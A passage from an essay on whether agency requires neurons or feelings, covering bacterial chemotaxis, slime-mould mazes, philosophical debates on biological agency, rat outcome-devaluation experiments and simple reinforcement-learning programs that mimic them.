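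Birds and mammals also evolved some more specific features independently. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four: many neurons in the areas that combine information, a region that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine to the combining areas, and patterns of activity that keep information in working memory. Because these features evolved twice, they are probably hard to replace, which is evidence that agency requires them. There would be similar evidence for a layered cortex if it had also evolved twice.

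But a feature may be hard to replace only in an animal built from vertebrate nerve cells. A crow that hasn't seen the platform for five minutes needs some record of it to choose the stone, and so would any machine given the same task. The task does not require dopamine, however. If dopamine matters because it helps the brain learn from rewards, a machine can use a number instead, as the Q-learner does.

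### From neurons to silicon

A sceptic about machines can accept all this and point out that every one of these animals is made of living cells. Suppose one hypothesis is that any system with the right organisation can be an agent, and another is that the system must also be made of neurons. Crows can be agents under either hypothesis, so evidence of agency in crows does not favour one over the other. The same is true of octopuses, bees and jellyfish. Convergence among animals can show that agency does not depend on a particular arrangement of neurons, but it cannot show whether a silicon system can be an agent.

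The same limit applies to claims about consciousness. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, suggest that corvids (such as crows) and cephalopods (such as octopuses) might be similarly responsive to relevant information in their own surroundings while using different mechanisms. They also mention Ned Block's "meat condition", the suggestion that consciousness may need something biological below the level of computation. Crows and octopuses are both biological, so the differences between their brains can't count against Block's suggestion.

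The absence of natural agents made of silicon is equally uninformative. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) arrange known systems, from single cells to people working with AI, according to features such as how complex their computation is. They find large empty regions, which they attribute to accidents of evolution, physical constraints and the limits of what engineers can design. Among systems without neurons, they think the gaps mark unrealised possibilities, since evolution tends to exploit only a few of the workable designs. Animals had to build on what they inherited, and none inherited silicon circuits. But an empty region doesn't show that anything could fill it.

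Evidence about silicon has to come from machines, and Lind's simulation provides a little. A program with no neurons made much the same choices as the ravens. Its task was easier, because Lind assumed that the animals already knew how to hold objects, move between rooms and deal with the experimenters. The program only had to choose the stone, not find it, carry it or drop it into the box. Still, anyone who thinks that the choice itself needs neurons has to explain what the ravens did in choosing that the program did not.

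## Whether organisms without neurons act

Most organisms have no neurons, yet some of them still seem to pursue goals. Bacteria gather around food, and a slime mould can connect two food sources by the shortest route through a maze. If these organisms are agents, agency does not require a nervous system. On most views, it then does not require experience either, since only a few biologists think that single cells feel anything.

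### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, about 2 micrometres long, swims with several long filaments, each turned by a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments wind into a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight line, which biologists call a run. When some of the motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second. It then sets off in a new, largely random direction.

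The cell cannot steer toward food, but it can delay the next tumble while conditions are improving. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells with a tracking microscope and found that runs lasted about a second on average. Runs toward a higher concentration of an attractive amino acid were longer than runs in plain fluid, while runs toward a lower concentration were about the same length.

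That small bias is enough to bring the cell closer to food. Suppose, for simplicity, that a cell moves along a line at 20 micrometres a second. Its runs last 1.5 seconds toward the food and 1 second away from it, and after each tumble it is equally likely to go either way. In ten runs it will typically travel 30 micrometres toward the food five times and 20 micrometres away from it five times. After about 13.5 seconds, including the tumbles, it is 50 micrometres closer, or 25 times its own length.

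To do this, the cell has to detect that conditions are improving. The difference in attractant concentration between its two ends, 2 micrometres apart, is tiny, but the cell could also compare concentrations over time. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland tested this possibility in 1972 by very quickly mixing *Salmonella*, a close relative, into a solution with more of an attractant. The cells stopped tumbling for a while, as if they were swimming toward food, even though the concentration was now the same at both ends of every cell. They must therefore have been comparing the current concentration with an earlier one.

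Experiments in the 1980s by Berg and his colleagues showed how far back the comparison goes. Roughly, the cell's tumbling depends on

D = average concentration over the last second − average over the three seconds before that

and a positive D makes a tumble less likely. Imagine a cell that has a lucky four-second run, during which the concentration rises steadily from 100 units to 104. At the end of it, D is 103.5 − 101.5 = 2, so the cell tends to keep going. Now it happens to tumble and heads back the way it came. One second later, D is 103.5 − 102.5 = 1, and the cell is still inclined to carry on although things are getting worse. After another second D is about −0.7, and the tendency to put off tumbling has gone.

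A much shorter comparison would mostly pick up chance variation in how many molecules reach the cell. A much longer one would be useless, because water molecules jostle a swimming bacterium well off course within about ten seconds.

The cell's memory is chemical.

1. Receptors with nothing bound to them keep an enzyme active, and the enzyme attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY.
2. The altered CheY drifts to the motors and makes them reverse, so the cell tumbles.
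3. When food molecules bind to the receptors, the enzyme slows down within a fraction of a second. Less altered CheY reaches the motors, and the run continues.
4. Over several seconds, another enzyme adds small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors. The tags bring the first enzyme back up to its usual activity.

The binding therefore reflects the current concentration, while the tags reflect the concentration a few seconds ago. The rate of tumbling depends on the difference. In a rich but uniform broth, the tags catch up and the cell goes back to tumbling about once a second.

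### A slime mould in a maze

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a bright yellow cell that has many nuclei and can grow as large as a dinner plate. It consists largely of a network of tubes through which fluid pulses back and forth.

In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and his colleagues let the slime mold Physarum polycephalum fill a maze, then put blocks of oat flour at the entrance and the exit. Over four hours it withdrew from the dead ends, and after four more it had formed one thick tube along the shortest route. It always kept the shorter path at a fork where one path was about a fifth shorter than the other, but kept each about equally often at a fork where the two differed by only about 2%.

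Nakagaki's team saw a primitive intelligence in this. But the slime mould did not search the maze for a way through, since it occupied every passage from the start and only had to decide what to abandon. A simple rule may explain how it did so: tubes that carry more fluid widen, and tubes that carry less shrink. Suppose tubes of 4 and 5 centimetres join the same two meals and begin equally wide. The shorter tube offers less resistance, so it carries 5/4 as much fluid. If each tube's capacity then adjusts to the flow it has just carried, the advantage multiplies, and after n rounds

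flow in the shorter tube / flow in the longer tube = (5/4)ⁿ

which is about 9 after ten rounds and 87 after twenty. No part of the organism has to compare the routes.

Ten years later, Atsushi Tero, Nakagaki and others laid out 36 oat flakes in the pattern of the cities around Tokyo and placed a slime mould on Tokyo itself. It spread over the whole map and within about a day had thinned to a network of tubes between the flakes. The region's railway was about 1.8 times as long as the shortest network that could join all the points. The slime mould's networks averaged 1.75 times that length, with equally direct journeys. Breaking one link at random would cut off part of the railway in about 4% of cases, against 14 to 20% for the slime mould's networks. The slime mould had only the positions of the cities to work from, so it did not copy the railway, as people often say it did. The networks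 are alike because both are compromises between total length, directness and resistance to breaks.

An experiment with a trap gives better evidence that the organism uses information about its past. In 2012 Chris Reid and his colleagues put a U-shaped barrier between the slime mould *Physarum* and some sugar. Anything that only heads toward the sugar will get stuck inside the U. But *Physarum* leaves a trail of slime as it moves and tends to avoid places already covered in slime. On clean agar, 96% of the slime moulds got round the barrier and reached the sugar within five days. When the researchers coated the whole surface with slime beforehand, so that an organism's own trail no longer stood out, only 33% did. The trail serves as a memory outside the body. Roboticists use the same kind of trap to test robots that have no map, and a robot can escape it by marking where it has been.

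### Agents without cognition

The philosopher Fulda argued in 2017 that bacteria create a dilemma for anyone who thinks agency presupposes cognition, because they must then classify bacteria as either automata or full-blown thinkers. In Fulda's view, bacteria adapt to their circumstances too well to be automata, but they cannot respond to reasons in the open-ended way that a thinker can. He therefore locates agency in the behaviour of the whole organism, as a capacity to respond to "affordances", the opportunities and dangers that its surroundings present.

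Fulda explains in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* that a system does one thing to reach a goal if it would have done something else had the goal required it. A cheetah, for example, turns left to catch a gazelle if it would have turned right had the gazelle gone right. Researchers can check this by changing the circumstances. If they move the food that bacteria are drifting towards, the bacteria change direction.

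*Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single cell that lives in ponds, is a better candidate for agency than a bacterium, which has no other response to try when its runs toward food keep failing. *Stentor* can bend away, reverse the beating of its hairs, contract, or detach and swim off when something keeps irritating it. Fulda cites a 2019 experiment showing that the order of these responses is not random.

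A thermostat also passes the test, because it would have switched the boiler off if the room had been warm. Fulda accepts this and says that thermostats and guided missiles have goals too, but that these come from their designers. He reserves the word "agent" for systems whose goals are intrinsic.

Tyler Burge, another philosopher, also finds agency in single cells, but he distinguishes them sharply from organisms that perceive. His "primitive agency" is behaviour by a whole organism that serves some function for it and comes from what he calls its central capacities. According to Pollon's *Agency in the Natural World* (2019), Burge extends it to amoebae and paramecia, and holds that it came before perception and other kinds of representation. According to a review of his 2010 book, *Origins of Objectivity*, he accepts that anatomy and physiology form a continuum from an amoeba's sensitivity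 to light up to human vision, but he thinks perception is a distinct natural kind. Someone who looks at a plate from the side sees a round plate, although its image on her eye is an ellipse, whereas a bacterium's receptors register only the molecules that reach them.

If Burge is right, agency does not require representations. But Pollon complains that nobody could refute Burge's account, because it is so unclear what "central" means. If the centre has to be a nervous system, amoebae are not agents after all. If a nucleus is enough, amoebae are agents, but bacteria, which have no nucleus, are not. The complaint is fair as far as Burge's wording goes, but the chemistry of *E. coli* suggests an answer. All its motors respond to the same supply of CheY, so what the whole cell does depends on a shared signal that could reasonably be called central.

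Pollon offers a more testable account, in which basic agency is moving toward the best place overall when several needs compete. The single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* needs light to make its food, but too much light damages it, so it has to settle where the light is moderate. Pollon found the same pattern in the water flea *Daphnia*. Bacteria also seem to qualify. In 1974 Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso gave *E. coli* an attractant and a repellent together, and the cells moved according to whichever had the stronger effect.

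### Whether agency explains anything

James DiFrisco doubts that creatures without reflection are true agents, and he has also argued that the idea of biological agency is useless to biologists. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue against the claim that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determined activity that neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain.

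Sceptics ask what a capacity for agency would add to explanations of how organisms without neurons behave. A biologist who wants to know why a wound closes can block a signalling molecule and see what happens, but cannot remove the organism's agency and leave everything else in place. Behaviour alone also does not reveal a goal. Animals reach death reliably and from many starting points, yet nobody thinks death is their goal. To identify the real goals, one has to ask which outcomes natural selection favoured, and then selection, rather than agency, explains the behaviour.

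DiFrisco and Gawne treat apparent decisions in the same way. When glucose runs low and lactose is available, *E. coli* turns on the genes for digesting lactose. The cell does this with a molecular switch that has two stable settings. Some lifeless chemical mixtures also flip between stable patterns, so this kind of switching need not be a choice. DiFrisco and Gawne are also unconvinced by the argument that human agency must have evolved from something like it. Flight evolved gradually too, but it doesn't follow that the wingless ancestors of birds had a limited ability to fly.

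Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, replies that his critics have mistaken agency, which is something to be explained, for a rival explanation. Photosynthesis consists of molecules absorbing light and passing electrons along, but nobody concludes that photosynthesis doesn't exist. Agency, he says, is likewise a real property that evolved mechanisms produce. Selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not when a particular fox will give up, which depends on how hungry it is, whether it has cubs to look after and how far ahead the hare is.

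Ball chooses a poor example when he calls a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, a pursuer with a goal as much as the fox is. A phage cannot swim. It drifts until it bumps into a bacterium, so nothing it senses can alter its course. The white blood cell in his essay for Quanta Magazine is a much better example because it follows a bacterium's chemical traces and changes direction when the traces do.

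Ball is right on the main point. A bacterium still finds food even if someone can explain every step from receptor to motor. Brains also consist of parts that follow local rules, so the slime mould's rule for widening tubes doesn't by itself show that it isn't an agent. But photosynthesis became an accepted concept in biology because scientists agree on what counts as photosynthesis and can measure how fast it happens. Ball concedes in Quanta Magazine that nobody has a comparable theory of agency. Henry Potter, who is working on one, suggests starting with measurable indicators for the different dimensions of agency. Researchers made the discoveries about runs, tumbles and methyl groups without needing to settle whether a bacterium is an agent.

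The evolutionary biologist Erik Svensson reopened the argument in October 2026. He allows that agency and natural purpose can be useful metaphors and can guide research. But he worries that biologists who take them literally will attribute human aims to evolution itself and look for an adaptation behind every trait. He says that what people perceive as agency is only a product of natural selection.

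A week later, Svensson (2026) criticised Ball's essay in *Agency in evolutionary biology*. He accuses Ball of treating agency as something mysterious that evolutionary theory could not explain even in principle, and asks why an animal's search for food cannot simply be the outcome of past selection. But Ball says that it is, and that evolution gives organisms their goals. Being a product of selection does not make goal-directed behaviour less real, since hearts are products of selection too, and they pump blood. Svensson's criticism is stronger against biologists who do present agency as an alternative to selection or mechanism, and Ball agrees that some of them have overreached.

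### A bacterium, a thermostat and a toy cart

People who count bacteria as agents usually want to exclude thermostats, and each way of excluding them has consequences for robots. A toy cart with a light sensor and enough memory for one earlier reading could drive straight while the light gets brighter and otherwise turn through a random angle. It would reach a lamp in much the same way as *E. coli* reaches food.

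| Possible requirement | Thermostat with a dial | Bacterium | Toy cart | Mapping vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the same end from many starting points | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Compares the present with the past | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Moves about and balances competing needs | no | yes | no | yes, floor against battery |
| Represents its surroundings | doubtful | doubtful | doubtful | yes |
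| Has goals that no designer gave it | no | yes | no | no |

The ability to compare the present with the past distinguishes the bacterium from the thermostat, but the cart has it too, and an engineer could give it to a thermostat by adding a chip. Pollon's requirement excludes the cart until someone gives it a battery gauge and a charging point. He specifies biological needs, and a battery is not one, but then the word "biological" excludes the machine however it behaves. Under Floridi and Sanders's criteria, the bacterium's status depends on whether one regards the methyl tags as part of its state or as a change in its rule.

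If agents need representations, then, awkwardly, the case for calling the vacuum cleaner an agent is stronger than the case for the bacterium, which is a living cell. The vacuum cleaner has a map, while the bacterium has only a running comparison. That comparison lags behind events, so the cell sometimes carries on for a second in the wrong direction. One might call this a mistake about which way the food lies. But the comparison can equally be described as a correct record of the last four seconds, and nothing in the cell's behaviour seems to favour one description over the other.

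Ball hopes that a theory of agency would show what artificial systems need to be genuine agents rather than just carry out instructions automatically. A bacterium does not seem to meet that standard, because its procedure is about as fixed as the cart's and it cannot choose whether to follow it. The hare that darts left or right depending on the terrain, its tiredness and its last turn is a more promising example, but it has a brain, so it doesn't show that organisms without neurons can act.

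Only the criterion in the last row of the table counts the bacterium as an agent and excludes every machine. Fulda relies on it, and one can defend it by appeal to self-maintenance or natural selection. But it concerns where a goal came from, which an observer could not discover by watching what the bacterium and the cart do, however long they watched. Shea draws the same contrast but counts AI systems as agents. He and Fulda could therefore agree on every fact about thermostats and bacteria and still disagree about which machines are agents.

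### What remains once the word is settled

Much of the dispute among biologists is also about the word "agency". DiFrisco and Gawne take it to be a psychological term that belongs with intentions and deliberation. Fulda says that he is not analysing the everyday notion and that biological agency need not involve a mind. Suppose everyone called a bacterium a "goal-seeker" if its behaviour adjusts to reach outcomes that selection favoured, and kept "agent" for creatures that deliberate. DiFrisco and Gawne could then accept that *E. coli* is a goal-seeker, and Fulda could accept that it is not an agent in their sense, without either side giving up any claim about chemistry or evolution.

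They would still disagree about whether goal-seekers are worth studying as a group, which depends on whether findings about one kind carry over to others. If the same measurements helped predict how bacteria, slime moulds and hares respond to conflicting signals, biologists would have a reason to keep the general concept, whatever they called it. DiFrisco and Gawne would be right that there is no research programme if every case had to be worked out from its own chemistry.

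A cell can use information about its past to reach food without neurons. This undermines the claim that all goal-directed behaviour needs a nervous system, but it is much weaker evidence about planning. No organism without neurons has done anything like what the New Caledonian crows did when they fetched one tool to get another. Neurons may be necessary for that in an animal, partly because they carry signals quickly across a large body. *Physarum*, which relies on moving fluid and chemicals, took eight hours to solve its maze. A machine can carry signals quickly through wires, so this reason for needing neurons would not apply to it.

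The question that depends least on definitions is what a bacterium is seeking. Adler found in the 1960s that mutants of *E. coli* that cannot digest galactose, a sugar, still swim toward it. The mutant's behaviour suggests that it is seeking whatever binds to its receptors, while its ancestry suggests that it is seeking food. This supports DiFrisco and Gawne's point that behaviour alone does not settle what an organism's goal is. The same is true of a trout that bites an angler's fly, though, and nobody concludes that the trout wanted feathers rather than food. But a trout that has been hooked may be warier of the next fly, whereas, as far as anyone knows, getting nothing from galactose does not stop the mutant from swimming toward it again.

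## Whether animals must feel an outcome to pursue it

A trout that avoids flies after an angler has hooked it may remember that biting one led to pain, or the pain may just have weakened its tendency to bite without leaving a memory of why. Likewise, a rat that presses a lever and receives sugar may be pressing to get the sugar or out of a habit formed by past rewards. The two look alike to an onlooker, but animal psychologists have a test that can tell them apart. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine have used it to argue that feelings play a particular role in pursuing goals, which is that an animal learns how much something is worth by feeling what it is like to consume it.

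### Goals and habits

Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, set two conditions for goal-directed action. The animal has to act on its knowledge of what the action leads to, and it has to want that outcome at the time. In a habit, past rewards have strengthened the link between a situation and a movement, so the situation triggers the movement even if the animal no longer wants the result. Someone who knows the power is out but still flicks a light switch is acting from habit.

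Researchers usually distinguish goal-directed action from habit by using outcome devaluation. They make a reward less attractive after training and see whether the animal stops working for it. Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2016) describe a typical version in *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*.

1. In separate sessions, a rat learns that one lever produces food pellets and another produces sugar solution.
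2. The experimenter lets the rat eat pellets until it has had enough of them.
3. The rat gets both levers together for the first time, but neither now produces anything.

Rats usually press the pellet lever less than the sugar lever. Because neither lever delivers food during the test, the rat cannot discover then that pellets have lost their appeal. It has to combine two things it learned separately, that this lever gives pellets and that it is tired of pellets. A rat acting from habit would press both levers equally, and so would a rat that was merely less hungry, though it would press both less.

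After much longer training, rats often fail the test and keep pressing for food they no longer want, so the same animal can press the same lever in pursuit of a goal or out of habit. Dolan and Dayan report the same change in people. Those who had practised a little stopped responding for a food they no longer wanted, while those who had practised a lot kept responding. In rats, damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, makes habits form early, while damage to a neighbouring part keeps behaviour goal-directed even after long training.

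### Rats that have to taste it again

A rat that knows what a lever produces does not always press it more when it becomes hungry. *Animal emotion* (Paul and Mendl, 2018) describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for protein pellets or a starchy solution, both new to them. Balleine then withheld food from some of the rats and tested them all without any reward. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others, but rats that had eaten the new food while hungry, before the test, did press more when they were hungry again.

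Rats make the opposite mistake when they go from hungry to full. Burton and Balleine (2022) write in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* that rats that learn to press a lever for food while hungry don't slow down when full, unless they have already eaten that food while full. The same is true of thirst. In one experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for dry pellets and the other for sugar solution. When the rats were later made thirsty, they worked harder for the solution only if they had drunk it while thirsty before.

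Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning, in which an animal learns how valuable an outcome is in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state. Burton and Balleine list similar results for warmth, sex and the effects of drugs. Even very young rats seem to need such experience, since pups that were short of food looked for it only if they had eaten while hungry before.

People rarely notice anything like this in themselves, perhaps because they have eaten most of their usual foods both hungry and full. Similar past experience may also explain why a 1996 experiment seemed to contradict Balleine's. Shipley and Colwill found that thirsty rats worked harder for sugar solution at once, without having tasted it while thirsty, but their solution was weaker than Balleine's. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they weakened theirs. They suggested that weak sugar solution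 tastes to a rat much like water, which it has drunk when thirsty all its life. The two-lever test needs no extra tasting because the rat learns what pellets are like on a full stomach while it eats its fill of them.

Some of the things a rat does to get food don't depend on incentive learning. In some of Balleine's experiments, rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the food. A change in hunger immediately changed how often they pushed the flap, but it didn't change how often they pressed the lever until they had eaten the food in the new state. Pushing the flap was the last step before the food, so perhaps the difference depended on how close each action was to the reward.

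Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, tested this by teaching 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the other half did the reverse. The rats practised for water over 15 sessions and then worked for sugar solution in a single half-hour session. Immediately afterwards, eight received an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, in a test without rewards, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others, but they performed the first action just as often.

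In a second experiment, another 16 rats had the injection immediately after working for the sugar. The next day, with the lever and chain unavailable, eight of them received 30 small drops of sugar solution and the other eight received the same amount of water. The day after that, the rats given sugar performed the first action less than the rats given water. The second action was equally rare in both groups.

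| What happened after the sugar session | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Illness six hours later | no drop | no drop |
| Illness at once, no further taste of sugar | no drop | drop |
| Illness at once, then another taste of sugar | drop | drop |

These results help settle a disagreement with the psychologist Robert Rescorla, who had found that after one bout of illness, rats worked less for a food even though they had not tasted it again. His rats did not have to push a flap to reach their food, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was their last step. Balleine and colleagues suggest that the last step is partly a Pavlovian response, a reaction to something the animal has learned to associate with food. A rat may press a lever next to the food partly because the lever has become attractive, and illness can remove that attraction directly.

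Balleine and colleagues have some evidence for calling an action Pavlovian besides its failure to fit their theory. In an earlier experiment, a signal for food made rats perform the second action of a sequence more vigorously but did not change the first. Damage to one part of the nucleus accumbens abolished the effect of such signals but not the effect of devaluation, and damage to another part did the opposite.

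### What pleasure and disgust might be for

Dickinson first met the problem on holiday in Sicily, as he and Balleine recall in their chapter of *Pleasures of the Brain* (2010). One afternoon he ate his first watermelon in a market square in Palermo and found it delicious. That evening he drank too much red wine and was violently sick. A couple of days later he was thirsty and walked back to the square to buy more watermelon. The sight of the slices made him feel slightly sick for a moment, but he remembered how good the melon had been and ignored the feeling. This time the melon tasted disgusting, and he never knowingly ate it again.

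His illness had given him an aversion to watermelon, because people and rats readily connect sickness with a new taste, even one from hours earlier. Yet he still wanted watermelon until he tasted it. Dickinson and Balleine infer that he had two systems. One contained his beliefs and desires, including his belief about the way to the square. The other consisted of bodily reactions, such as gagging, to poison, hunger and thirst, and represented nothing. The aversion was in the second system and had no direct effect on the first.

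They propose that conscious feeling connects the two.

1. Hunger, thirst or illness changes how an animal's body reacts to a food.
2. When the animal next consumes the food, it feels this reaction as pleasure or disgust while it is also perceiving the food.
3. Having the feeling and the perception together changes the value that the animal gives the food.
4. From then on the animal acts on the new value, even when the food is nowhere in sight.

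This would answer an old question about why animals feel anything. Natural selection acts on behaviour, and a direct connection from taste buds to muscles could make an animal swallow food and spit out poison without any feelings. But such a connection would not help an animal decide whether to walk across town for a melon. An indirect link also lets other considerations affect what an animal does. A hungry farmer can save seed for spring because her hunger does not dictate her actions. *An Interface Problem*, a set of lecture slides, quotes an earlier paper in which Dickinson and Balleine say that incentive learning frees goal-directed actions "from the tyranny of primary motivation".

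If they are right, experience explains how rats and people come to have their goals, and doesn't just happen to accompany their agency. That would be much better evidence that agents need experience than the fact that familiar agents have it.

The experiments show that eating a food can change how hard a rat will work for it, but not that the rat has to feel anything for this to happen. In 1995 Balleine, Dickinson and a colleague came closer to testing this by giving rats an anti-nausea drug while they tasted a food that had made them ill. The drug weakened the effect of tasting the food, so the rats were more willing to work for it afterwards than they would have been without the drug. Nausea, or the bodily process behind it, therefore seems to be part of how the food's value changes. But the drug would have acted on both the process and the feeling, so the result doesn't show which of them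 changed the value.

The distinction between conscious feelings and the unconscious core processes of emotion and motivation is central to the work of the neuroscientist Kent Berridge. In *Evolving Concepts*, Berridge (2018) puts words such as "liking" in quotation marks when he means the unconscious processes. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. If unconscious "liking" can occur when a rat drinks sugar solution, it might change the solution's value without the rat enjoying the drink. Dickinson and Balleine reply that if Dickinson hadn't felt disgusted, he would probably still be looking for watermelon on hot days. That seems plausible, but in an ordinary case like his the feeling and the bodily process occur together. To separate them, an experimenter would have to remove a rat's feelings and leave its reactions intact, and nobody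 knows how to do that.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, suggest another explanation, which does not involve feelings: an animal's idea of a reward can become vague with practice. Someone who has often gone to the market for watermelon may come to expect "something juicy" there. If illness has put him off the taste of watermelon in particular, the vaguer expectation will still draw him to the market, and he will change his mind only when he tastes the melon. This explanation fits animals with long practice better than it fits the rats in the illness experiments, which had worked for sugar only once. Still, it shows that tasting a food again might matter because of the information it provides.

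The evidence also comes from very few kinds of animal. Paul and Mendl noted in 2018 that nobody had replicated these experiments in any species except rats. They think crows and their relatives are good candidates for further tests. If a New Caledonian crow had to taste a food while hungry before it would travel farther to fetch it, the requirement would seem less likely to be peculiar to rodents.

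### A lever that signals salt

An experiment with salt seems to show animals doing what Balleine's rats could not. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, put 12 rats in a box where a metal lever sometimes slid out of the wall with a sound. After each appearance, a tube squirted a salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar solution, and a third signalled neither. After at least 50 squirts of each solution, the rats nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

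The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that produce a craving for salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before. They did not taste the salt again until later that day, when they licked their lips about 40 times as often as they had in training. Some days later, when their salt balance had returned to normal, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the very salty solution again.

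These rats had known the salt only as disgusting, yet they did not have to taste it in the new state before the lever attracted them. Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula that, leaving out later events, amounts to

value of the lever now = value learned in the past + log κ

where κ depends on the state of the brain and is 1 in the state in which the rat was trained. Since the logarithm of 1 is 0, the lever then keeps the value the rat learned. Suppose that value is −2. If the craving raises κ to 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3, the lever's value jumps to about +1 without any new learning. The craving cannot simply add the same amount to everything, because the rats did not warm to the lever that signalled nothing. The salt lever must have brought saltiness itself to mind, and not only the memory of something nasty.

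Dickinson and Balleine can accept all this, because approaching a lever may not be goal-directed action. The lever was not salty, and pressing it had never produced salt. Rats approach and nibble things that signal food, whether or not this gets them any food, and Dayan and Berridge think that these rats would probably have done so even if it had left them worse off. Pigeons, for example, keep pecking at a light that signals grain even when each peck cancels the grain. Paul and Mendl describe an experiment in which four-day-old chicks could reach their food only by walking away from it. Most failed because they could not stop walking toward it.

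A goal-directed animal acts on what its action leads to, so it would stop approaching a lever if approaching made it lose the reward. The salt experiment did not test this, so it does not show that the rats would have stopped. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with tests in which rats had to work for salt and did not pursue it until they had tasted it while salt-deprived.

Some experiments on working for salt are harder to interpret because they seem to show goal-directed action without incentive learning but probably have another explanation. Dolan and Dayan describe thirsty rats that learned to press a lever for either water or a salty drink. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats that had worked for the salty drink pressed more, although the lever no longer produced anything. But in 1983 Dickinson and a colleague found that salt-deprived rats pressed just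 as much if they had received the salty drink in the same box without having to press for it and had earned only water by pressing. The box itself probably reminded them of salt and excited them, which made them press more.

The salt experiment does rule out a stronger claim, that bodily need can affect what attracts an animal only after the animal has enjoyed that thing. But it leaves some room for feelings, because more than 80% of the rats licked their lips at the lever before any salt arrived, as they would at a pleasant taste. Perhaps imagining salt already felt good to them. If so, an animal could sometimes discover what it needs from how it feels when reminded of it. But then Dickinson and Balleine would have to explain why imagining sugar solution did not do the same for their thirsty rats.

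### Two levers and three programs

Trying to build a program that behaves like the rats makes it clearer what these experiments require. Suppose a program has learned that one lever gives pellets and another gives sugar, each worth 10 points. Somebody then spoils the pellets, so their true value falls to 0. Afterwards the program can press either lever, but at first neither gives anything.

A learner like the one in the two-room game has only a stored value for each lever:

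Q(pellet lever) = 10 and Q(sugar lever) = 10.

Spoiling the pellets does not alter either number, so the learner presses both levers equally. If the levers start working again, its number for the pellet lever will fall only after it presses that lever. If it corrects half of each error, the number will fall from 10 to 5, then 2.5 and then 1.25. Dolan and Dayan connect habits with learners of this kind.

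Another program uses a world model, which records what each lever produces. It stores the value of each product separately and works out the value of an action when it has to choose:

value of pressing a lever = value of what the lever produces.

Once the pellets' value is 0, it calculates a value of 0 for the pellet lever and 10 for the sugar lever. It stops pressing the pellet lever at once, even though it has never pressed that lever and received a bad pellet.

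But something has to change the stored value of the pellets from 10 to 0. A third program could have the same world model but revise a food's value only when it eats that food. It would press both levers in the morning, although its model correctly predicts what each one produces. After eating one spoiled pellet in another room, it would come back and stop pressing the pellet lever.

| Program | After the pellets spoil | After one spoiled pellet in another room |
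|---|---|---|
| Stored action values | presses both levers | still presses both |
| World model, with the new value entered directly | presses only the sugar lever | no change |
| World model that revises values by consuming | presses both levers | presses only the sugar lever |

The third program behaves much like Balleine's rats, and one can describe everything it does without mentioning pleasure or disgust. Adding hunger or thirst is not difficult either. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models the craving for salt with a reinforcement learner that tracks how far its body is from a healthy balance. In a simple version of the idea,

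reward = distance from the target before eating − distance from the target after eating.

Suppose the target is 10 units of salt and a mouthful adds 3. If an animal has 4 units, the mouthful moves it from 6 units away from the target to 3, which gives a reward of 3. If it already has 10, the same mouthful moves it 3 units away from the target, which gives a reward of −3. A program that records these rewards only when it eats will need a mouthful in each state to learn what salt is worth. If it can calculate them in advance, it will seek salt as soon as it runs low, as Robinson and Berridge's rats did.

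Mannella and colleagues also modelled the two-lever test in more realistic detail, using a simulated rat with a simplified version of the brain circuits involved. The simulated rat reproduced the results of the test and the effects of damage to several brain areas. For example, real rats with damage to part of the amygdala press both levers equally after eating their fill of one food, and the simulated rat did the same when the researchers disabled the corresponding part of the model.

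A machine can therefore pass psychologists' test for goal-directed action in animals, and its designers do not have to give it feelings first. Someone who accepts Dickinson and Balleine's hypothesis could say that a number that represents how good a program's food is, and changes the program's goals, is itself a simple feeling. But then feelings are easy to build, and a need for them would not prevent machines from being agents. If the number is not a feeling, the program pursues its sugar without one. The experiments with rats do not support the claim that the program is not really pursuing anything because it feels nothing.

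These programs undermine the inference from how rats pursue outcomes to how any agent must, but they don't show that rats lack feelings. A quartz clock keeps time without a pendulum, but that doesn't show that a grandfather clock has no pendulum or that its pendulum does nothing. A rat's brain may use felt pleasure to do what a program does with a number. Nor can a program weaken the evidence for rats' feelings from the brain anatomy they share with people. Whether every capable agent needs a world model, as some researchers have tried to prove, is a separate question.

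### Acting on what one cannot see

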